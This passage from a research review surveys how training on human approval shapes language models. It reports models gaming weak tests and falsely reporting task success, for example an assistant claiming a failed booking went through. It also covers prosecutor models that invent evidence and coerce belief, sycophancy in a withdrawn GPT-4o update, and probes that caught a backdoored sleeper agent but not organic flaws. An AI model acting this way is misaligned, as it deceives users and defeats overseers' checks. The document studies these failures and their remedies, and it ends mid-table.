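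Avoiding a common bug improves a program, but it also removes a clue that the rest of the code may be unreliable. This makes the false positive rate harder to interpret, because the rate excludes programs that training fixed completely but includes those that went from two bugs to one. Reviewers may accept more of these because the obvious bug is gone, even if the remaining bug is no harder to find.

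### Problems with missing endings

The researchers who retested the reading half also looked at the code for the programming half. That code cut off every problem description at 384 tokens, which removed the end of roughly 30 to 35% of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, so a longer program would lose its ending and probably fail its tests.

The critics think these limits may have encouraged the hard-to-read style. Helper functions take up space, so a strict limit favors dense code. A model given only part of the problem may also add complicated conditions to cover whatever the missing part might require.

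They would still be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect. Their view seems right, because the limits don't explain why wrong programs passed the reviewers' tests, while the reward for passing simple tests explains it directly. The finding about readability is less certain. Retraining the model with longer limits would show whether it still stopped using helper functions.

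The critics measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%, close to the original figure, but did not repeat the training or the human review. The programming result therefore has fewer known faults than the reading result, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

### A detector that worked only on planted flaws

If reviewers can't recognize a misleading program, developers might look for signs of it inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one from a single pair of examples, in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, and the probe scored other outputs by how far their activations lay along it.

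The probe worked almost perfectly on the "sleeper agent", the model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would give 50%.

Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and kept the best result. This probe did little or no better than guessing on the programs from their own trained model. Its failure is more convincing because keeping the best of many results should have made the probe look more accurate than it was.

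A difference between the two models may explain the result. The sleeper agent behaves normally until it sees the trigger, so its activations may differ sharply depending on whether the trigger is present. The model trained on two simple tests never had a separate misleading mode. It wrote the kind of programs that had earned rewards, and it may not have represented the wrong ones as wrong. The probe's failure is therefore not evidence that the model was hiding something, but it is a good reason not to trust a detector that has worked only on deliberately planted flaws.

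### A correct reward can also make work harder to check

Code can become less readable even when the reward has no errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose substantially, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, much of the text was unintelligible even when the answer was right.

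Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid trainers 45 seconds to judge each solution. The trainers saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and never learned whether their verdicts were correct. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had almost 16,000 verdicts. Training the model had made its solutions slower to judge and the verdicts less accurate, particularly on problems that the model could not solve reliably. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's own summary, reports that the trainers made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

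This model's reward included no human judgment, real or imitated, yet its work still became harder to judge. A higher error rate after training therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned to exploit human approval. Some of the difficulty may also have come from the 45-second time limit, which is less adequate for longer solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we don't know whether the trainers accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more right ones. A person who can't follow a solution may well reject it. But in the programming experiment, reviewers who couldn't follow the code could still run tests, and training had prepared the model to pass tests like theirs. Unclear code is much more dangerous when the reviewer's tests are also unreliable.

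### Training a model to be checked

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the gain in accuracy without losing legibility, by which they mean how easily a reader can check a solution. Their method is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier estimates whether they are correct. In the ideal outcome, two conditions hold:

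- **Completeness:** on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Real models can only approximate these conditions. In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the starting model and earlier provers. The prover is then told to be either helpful, by writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, by writing wrong solutions that convince it. The next verifier also trains on those wrong solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

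The reward depends on the verifier's score. If *V* is a solution's score minus the average score of the solutions in its batch, the prover receives:

| | Score above average | Score average or below |
|---|---|---|
| Right solution in the helpful role, or wrong one in the sneaky role | *V* | −1 |
| Wrong solution in the helpful role, or right one in the sneaky role | −*V* | −1 |

The more convincing a helpful prover's mistake is, the more reward it loses. Training on approval alone instead gives the most convincing mistake the highest reward.

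Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave the prover the verifier's score when its solution suited its role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and a fixed penalty otherwise. This worked less well, they suspect because the two roles quickly developed recognizable styles, which let the verifier identify the sneaky prover's work without finding the mistake. A verifier that relies on style is no better at catching a wrong solution written in the helpful style.

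The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were correct much more often than the starting model's, and people could check them just as accurately. But OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved only about half as much as a model rewarded for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

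The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people seemed to find them harder to spot. The evidence comes from a pilot study with only ten trainers, who judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the tax by training one model to solve problems and another to translate the finished solutions into a form that is easier to check. The researchers report clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but they leave a proper test with human readers to future work.

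These methods depend on knowing the right answers during training. A developer who has those answers could reward correctness directly, and would use the game to make the model's work easier to follow. The game can't yet replace human approval on tasks without known answers.

### How well programmers catch AI mistakes

Experienced programmers can miss errors even in a single line of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw a short function and an AI-written assertion, a line that states what should be true of the function's output and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

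The largest gap was on a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, each listed once. The faulty assertion did not remove duplicates from the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realized it was wrong, while 92% recognized the correct version.

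The programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They took an average of 123 seconds to catch a faulty assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, the programmers were more confident than with no explanation but less accurate (54.3% versus 62.7%), although Kaufman and colleagues treat the accuracy comparison as anecdotal. Programming experience did not predict accuracy.

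The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so people may be just as bad at judging one another's mistakes. It also didn't compare models before and after training on approval. It measures a weakness that such training could exploit, and suggests that the student reviewers in the APPS experiment were not unusually careless.

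Reviewers who know a project well can be stricter than its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have refused roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions, although the AI systems could not revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor would. A reward based on such maintainers' judgments could therefore be harder to exploit than one based only on tests.

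But much AI-written code never receives that kind of attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the AI research projects it studied, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as reviewers had in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but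 the code could also have fewer faults, or each change could contain more routine lines.

Reviewers say they are more cautious about AI-written code. For all eight kinds of change in a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without an explanation, even when the automated checks had passed. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one, and only 21 rated it higher. The survey measured what reviewers said they would do, which may differ from what they do when they are busy. The experiment on assertions also suggests that an explanation may increase reviewers' confidence without helping them find the mistake.

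If reviewers were letting through more faulty code, developers should have to repair it later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for this at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely to submit new features. After adjusting for their higher overall activity, the difference in fixes was 0.3 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.78). The researchers call the result suggestive because they could not tell whether a fix repaired code introduced by the earlier change.

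## What models learn when persuasion itself is the reward

The reviewers in the programming experiment were trying to approve correct code, but the reward was flawed because their tests were weak. A reward can also ignore correctness and depend only on how far a model changes a listener's mind, which is the extreme case of training on human reactions. Being right then earns the model more reward only when the truth is more convincing.

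### Prosecutors who invent evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors, using 1,221 cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see, and an invented fact is fairly easy to identify because it is not on the list. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn the juror, also a language model, gave a probability that the defendant was guilty.

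The prosecutors were small models from the open Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them on 1,121 of the cases for 100 steps and kept the other 100 for testing. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was:

juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief in guilt

A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1, so the largest possible gain with the stubborn juror was 0.9.

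| Trials with the stubborn juror | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift, 4-billion model | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Average belief shift, 8-billion model | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Invented claims per trial | about 1 | more than 6 |

Wei and colleagues also counted how many of 11 misaligned strategies, such as spreading rumours or making threats, a prosecutor used in each trial. The number rose by more than 25% for both models. Nobody had asked the prosecutor to use these strategies, and its instructions required it to be honest about what it presented.

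In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. It also told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Wei and colleagues classify this as belief coercion, which means dictating what the listener should conclude.

A human juror would have noticed that a surveillance video didn't belong in a trial from 1913 or earlier, but the model playing the juror had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. An invented fact counted as much as a real one, and the prosecutor could make it fit the case perfectly. The 4-billion-parameter model invented evidence in 73% of trials after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training against the stubborn juror, which demanded stronger evidence but had no way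 to check it.

The habit carried over to two situations the models had not trained on, one where a seller encourages a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist advises a patient. The 8-billion-parameter model's invented claims more than doubled in these situations.

The model that played the juror also did the counting, in a separate role as auditor. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 trials agreed with 95% of them, but those trials came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct, not from the models that invented the most.

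### Honest arguments also worked

Wei and colleagues then prompted the untrained models to argue in many different ways, collected 8,800 trials, and measured how strongly each of 42 strategies was associated with the juror's final belief. They adjusted for the strength of each case, the model, and the prompt.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and invented evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts. Several strategies that Wei and colleagues consider acceptable were also associated with larger shifts, including logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point). The label "acceptable" is generous, since it also covers time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear.

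The reward did not distinguish between the two groups. Wei and colleagues suggest that training could therefore favour whichever effective strategies were easiest to find. Inventing a decisive fact may be easier than building a case from the available facts, especially when those are weak.

### Whether the model knew its claims were false

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model recognizes that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the model doesn't recognize this.

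To tell them apart, they took 100 invented claims from each of three stages of training (steps 0, 50 and 100) and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. They asked in two ways:

- **Directly:** the model saw the case, the evidence and the claim, and had to answer true or false.
- **In role:** the model was back in the trial, at the point just before it had made the claim. The judge interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer.

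Their illustration comes from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for murder, during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The claim was that no one reported seeing a phantom that night. (It is an odd choice, because the auditor's own instructions say not to count claims that something was absent.)

The models labeled some of their invented claims false and others true, so Wei and colleagues conclude that both deception and hallucination were involved. Claims from later in training were easier to identify as false, which suggests that the inventions had become more blatant. Yet later models were worse than earlier ones at identifying the same claims as false. Models also made more mistakes in role than when asked directly.

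The test is better evidence that the model could recognize a false claim than of what it represented when it made the claim. A model that calls its claim true while in role may be mistaken, or it may recognize that the claim is false and still defend it. Every claim in the test was false, so training might just have made the models more inclined to answer "true".

### Which remedies worked

Before training, telling the models which strategies were forbidden reduced the number of misaligned strategies by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Teaching the models to imitate 614 clean trials first reduced it by up to 45%. But both improvements faded once training rewarded only the juror's belief. The models sometimes listed the forbidden strategies correctly in their written reasoning, then used them anyway.

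Training the models to detect invented claims helped even less. They learned to detect them almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as models trained on belief alone. This makes sense, because recognizing a false claim did not change the reward for making it.

Changing the reward worked much better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy the auditor found, and trained for 200 steps.

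| Starting point for training with the penalty | Reduction in misaligned strategies (4B, 8B) | Increase in belief shift (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 57%, 55% | 27%, 26% |
| Instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 72%, 61% | 31%, 49% |

This made the models less persuasive. With the ordinary prompt and no penalty, training had increased the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The best combination gave a balance of persuasion and misconduct comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

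The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted evidence. One possible reason is that it applied only once per strategy in each trial, so the first invented fact lowered the reward by 0.3 and later ones did not lower it further. Wei and colleagues did not test a penalty for each invention.

A model might also learn to hide misconduct from the auditor rather than stop misbehaving, because the same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the result. The small human check is reassuring because it included models trained with the penalty.

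### Persuasion and accuracy with human listeners

People might be harder to fool than a juror told to believe the evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each discussed a political issue with a model that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

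In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on data from real people in 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the system used best-of-N selection to choose one of at least 12 replies to show to a real person.

| Change for two Llama models (percentage points) | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
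| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

Selecting for persuasion made the models slightly less accurate, while imitating persuasive conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive. An AI model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

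Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy than the reward model did. The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to rely on facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts.

Evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that false claims accompanied whatever persuaded people, rather than persuading people themselves. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

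The number of claims mattered much more. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

The Old Bailey trials may have encouraged invention partly because their evidence was limited. A prosecutor who wants to make more claims than the list of evidence can support has to invent the rest. A model discussing immigration or taxes can draw on everything it learned in training, though its accuracy may still suffer as it tries to supply more facts.

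### How AI models beat expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested how far this advantage in volume goes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they compared AI models with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters.

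The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each message and averaged 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI model to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

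These models were told to persuade but weren't trained on the listeners' reactions, so the study doesn't show what such training would do. But it makes the credulous juror at the Old Bailey seem less unrealistic. In a conversation of about 15 minutes, people gave almost no signal for penalizing false claims. The AI models' effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of 10 months, so a reward measured right after the conversation would mostly reflect changes of mind that didn't last.

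### Competing for simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for customers, voters and social-media users. The audiences were simulated, so the results do not show how the public responds to dishonest messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters with different life stories, each of whom chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained two open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the messages that most of the characters preferred. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the characters' comments.

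GPT-4o checked the results against the original product description, candidate biography or news article. The table shows some of the rates for models trained on the comments.

| Messages with a problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresented the product (Llama) | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign messages with disinformation (Llama) | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social-media posts with disinformation (Qwen) | 1.7% | 4.8% |
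| Social-media posts with disinformation (Llama) | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report large relative increases, including 188.6% for Qwen's social-media posts, but most of the underlying rates are low. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from the version with comments.

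The increase in misrepresentation could explain only a small part of the gain in sales. The Llama model trained on comments won about 56% of comparisons against the original model, 6 points more than an even split, but the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

Some of the disinformation may have been careless. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the figure in the news article was at least 78. The difference is unlikely to have made the post much more engaging.

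El and Zou asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and the trained Llama model's version won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is good evidence that its pitches appealed to both real people and the simulation. It doesn't show that buyers fell for false claims, because the test measured only appeal.

The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign messages did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. El and Zou also point out that real users can use outside knowledge and penalize fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

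### What changes when someone can answer back

No informed opponent challenged the persuader's claims in any of these experiments. Researchers have compared persuasion with and without such an opponent using two formats. In debate, two experts argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

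*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions from QuALITY, the dataset in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. Only the experts could read the story, but they could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Of the 19 participants, 12 were members of New York University's debate team. GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions.

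| Who argued | Judges' accuracy in debate | Judges' accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The 10-point advantage of human debate would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, the two formats showed no detectable difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so when it defended one as a consultant, judges were wrong only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

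More skilled persuaders seem to help judges in debate and mislead them in consultancy. The evidence is weak, however, because GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from the human results in either format.

The judge's mistakes support the same conclusion. In 52% of the human consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A more skilled consultant would presumably hide that evidence even better. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well, a problem that more skill should correct.

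An opponent can make honest arguments score better than misleading ones because of how debaters were scored. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for the debater's answer. Suppose an honest argument leaves the judge at 50%, which scores −1. A misleading argument raises the probability to 80% if it goes unchallenged, for a score of −0.32, but lowers it to 20% if the opponent exposes it, for a score of −2.32. The misleading argument then has the higher expected score only if the opponent exposes it less than about 34% of the time. Without an opponent, the judge has to find the fault alone, so the risk of exposure is usually much lower.

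Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. It may fail if the refutation is too complicated for the judge to follow, or if both experts share the same mistaken belief. Michael and colleagues caution that dishonest debaters might find better strategies under stronger pressure to win. Their judges also learned the right answer after every session, which few annotators do.

Other studies used language models as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), which supplied human verdicts for the reading experiment, gives its main finding in its title. Two models argued for opposite answers over several rounds, and the researchers swapped the answers between the speaking positions so that an advantage for one position would not favour the right answer.

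*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win over a judge in debates. The better a model was at winning, the more its debates helped judges find the right answer, although the relationship was small. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent was less useful. The study gives three reasons: the judge doesn't know how strong the case for the other answer is, can't compare the arguments side by side, and is easier to exploit when nobody objects.

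Judges in the reading studies started with no reason to prefer either answer, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, which many already had opinions about. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

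### How much applies to ordinary training on approval

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. As in consultancy, annotators in ordinary training don't hear from an informed opponent. They often compare two answers, which gives them some of the benefit of a debate, but neither answer responds to the other. If the same model wrote both answers, both may contain the same mistake.

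Unlike the prosecutor at the Old Bailey, an assistant can change its answer. If annotators tend to prefer right answers, it can gain more approval by becoming more accurate. The prosecutor had to argue for guilt whether or not the defendant had committed the crime, so it could improve only its argument. The model in the original reading experiment was similarly limited because it rarely had enough of the text to find the right answer. The sixfold increase in invented claims is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a model can do well by being right.

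People are insensitive to false claims, which is a problem in both the political experiments and ordinary approval training. Their preference for longer answers may make it worse, because longer answers have room for more claims. Ordinary approval training could therefore reward models for making many factual claims, which is what made them persuasive in the political experiments, even if no developer wanted a persuasive model.

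Commercial training may have this effect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training of the model. OpenAI has not published the details of that training, so human approval is only one possible cause.

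## Models trained on their own users' ratings

In April 2025, a month after releasing the GPT-4o version used in the persuasion experiments, OpenAI updated the model again. The new version flattered ChatGPT's users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This time OpenAI explained part of the training, saying it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

Developers like user ratings because they are free and because satisfied users tend to come back. But some of the differences between users and paid annotators make it easier for a model to win approval without being right.

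### What changes when the user is the judge

Users usually have a stake in the answer. Someone who asks whether they were right to walk out on a friend may badly want to hear "yes", while an annotator reading the same exchange has little reason to care. Users also tend to rate an answer immediately, before they have acted on it. And when a user states something false, they usually believe it, while an annotator may not.

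A model can also learn more about a user than about an annotator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages reveal something about the person who will rate the answer. The distinction between users and annotators is not sharp, however, because some annotators, including those behind HH-RLHF, chat with the model themselves.

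Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might favour answers that agree with a false belief. Judges may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the belief, or they may share it and prefer the answer they think is right. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent labelling.

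To see how large the effect could be, suppose people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. The last column gives the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula, where a positive gap means the agreeing answer gets the higher reward.

| Who judges | Agreeing answer chosen | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stated the belief | 70% | +0.85 |
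| Independent annotators, 20% of whom share it | 38% | −0.49 |
| Independent annotators, 60% of whom share it | 54% | +0.16 |

If independent annotators rated the answers instead of the users, the bias would reverse for an unusual misconception but only shrink for a popular one. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute would not help, because each side would reward answers that agree with it. The reward model could then learn to favour answers that match whatever the user believes.

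Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. To test it directly, researchers could have the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of strangers judge the same pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's judgments.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

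OpenAI said in a short post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), says that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to the longer account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

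Adding a reward can have this effect even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose the original reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the original reward has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

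Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

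The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI says it uses such tests to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers were the only check described in the account that did not depend on users' approval or on evaluations designed for other problems, and OpenAI overruled them.

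Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's explanation of the cause. Neither account gives the weights of the rewards, the results of the A/B test or a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. Neither describes an otherwise identical training run without the thumbs ratings, which would show how much they contributed. OpenAI calls the explanation an "early assessment" and adds that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. We can be confident that the update made the model more sycophantic, since OpenAI had good reason not to admit it, but much less confident about how much the ratings contributed.

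It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. The first account lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the ways OpenAI teaches its models, while the second calls it an additional signal introduced by the update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings for something other than a direct reward.

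Neither account includes information on whether the updated model gave more false answers. The case is therefore evidence about flattery, which doesn't have to include factual errors. For example, telling someone that a bad business idea is brave may be terrible advice without being false.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

A live test at Meta provides detail that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They used it to train three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments, but each gave a different weight to the reward for predicted hearts.

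| | No reward for hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users had often given hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model trained most heavily on hearts learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in reply after reply. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length.

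Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. A reward model can therefore predict users' reactions very well and still reward needless goodbyes, because a heart is a poor measure of whether an answer was useful.

Hearts are also rare, appearing on only about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase meant roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000. The users who gave them, and the conversations where they did, were probably not typical. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

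Han and colleagues found that the two rewards generally rose together, so the lower helpfulness scores do not prove that users and annotators wanted opposite things. They attribute the lower scores to optimizing for more goals at once. Their main results cover reactions, tone, helpfulness and safety, so whether the answers became less accurate remains open.

### False claims about bookings and products

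Williams and colleagues designed a task in which users reward an answer that is plainly false. An AI assistant tries to book something for a user, such as a flight, but its booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a poor rating if the assistant mentions the error and a good one if it reports success.

After training on these ratings, the assistant often lied that the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it carried on as if it had not yet tried to book, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. This resembles Lang and colleagues' software-installation example.

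Language models simulated the users in this experiment, mainly the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Williams and colleagues were training. Each round of training made replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and replies from the worst-rated ones less likely. The assistant showed almost no harmful behaviour on most tasks at first, but learned it within a few rounds. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

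*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The false claims in the study are about products in a simulated shop. A shopper can see only the prices and asks the assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant sees a table of features, which may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or leave this unknown.

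The models had already gone through RLHF for an earlier paper, *RLHS*, using ratings given right after the conversation. The table shows how often one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model, claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

| Information available to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
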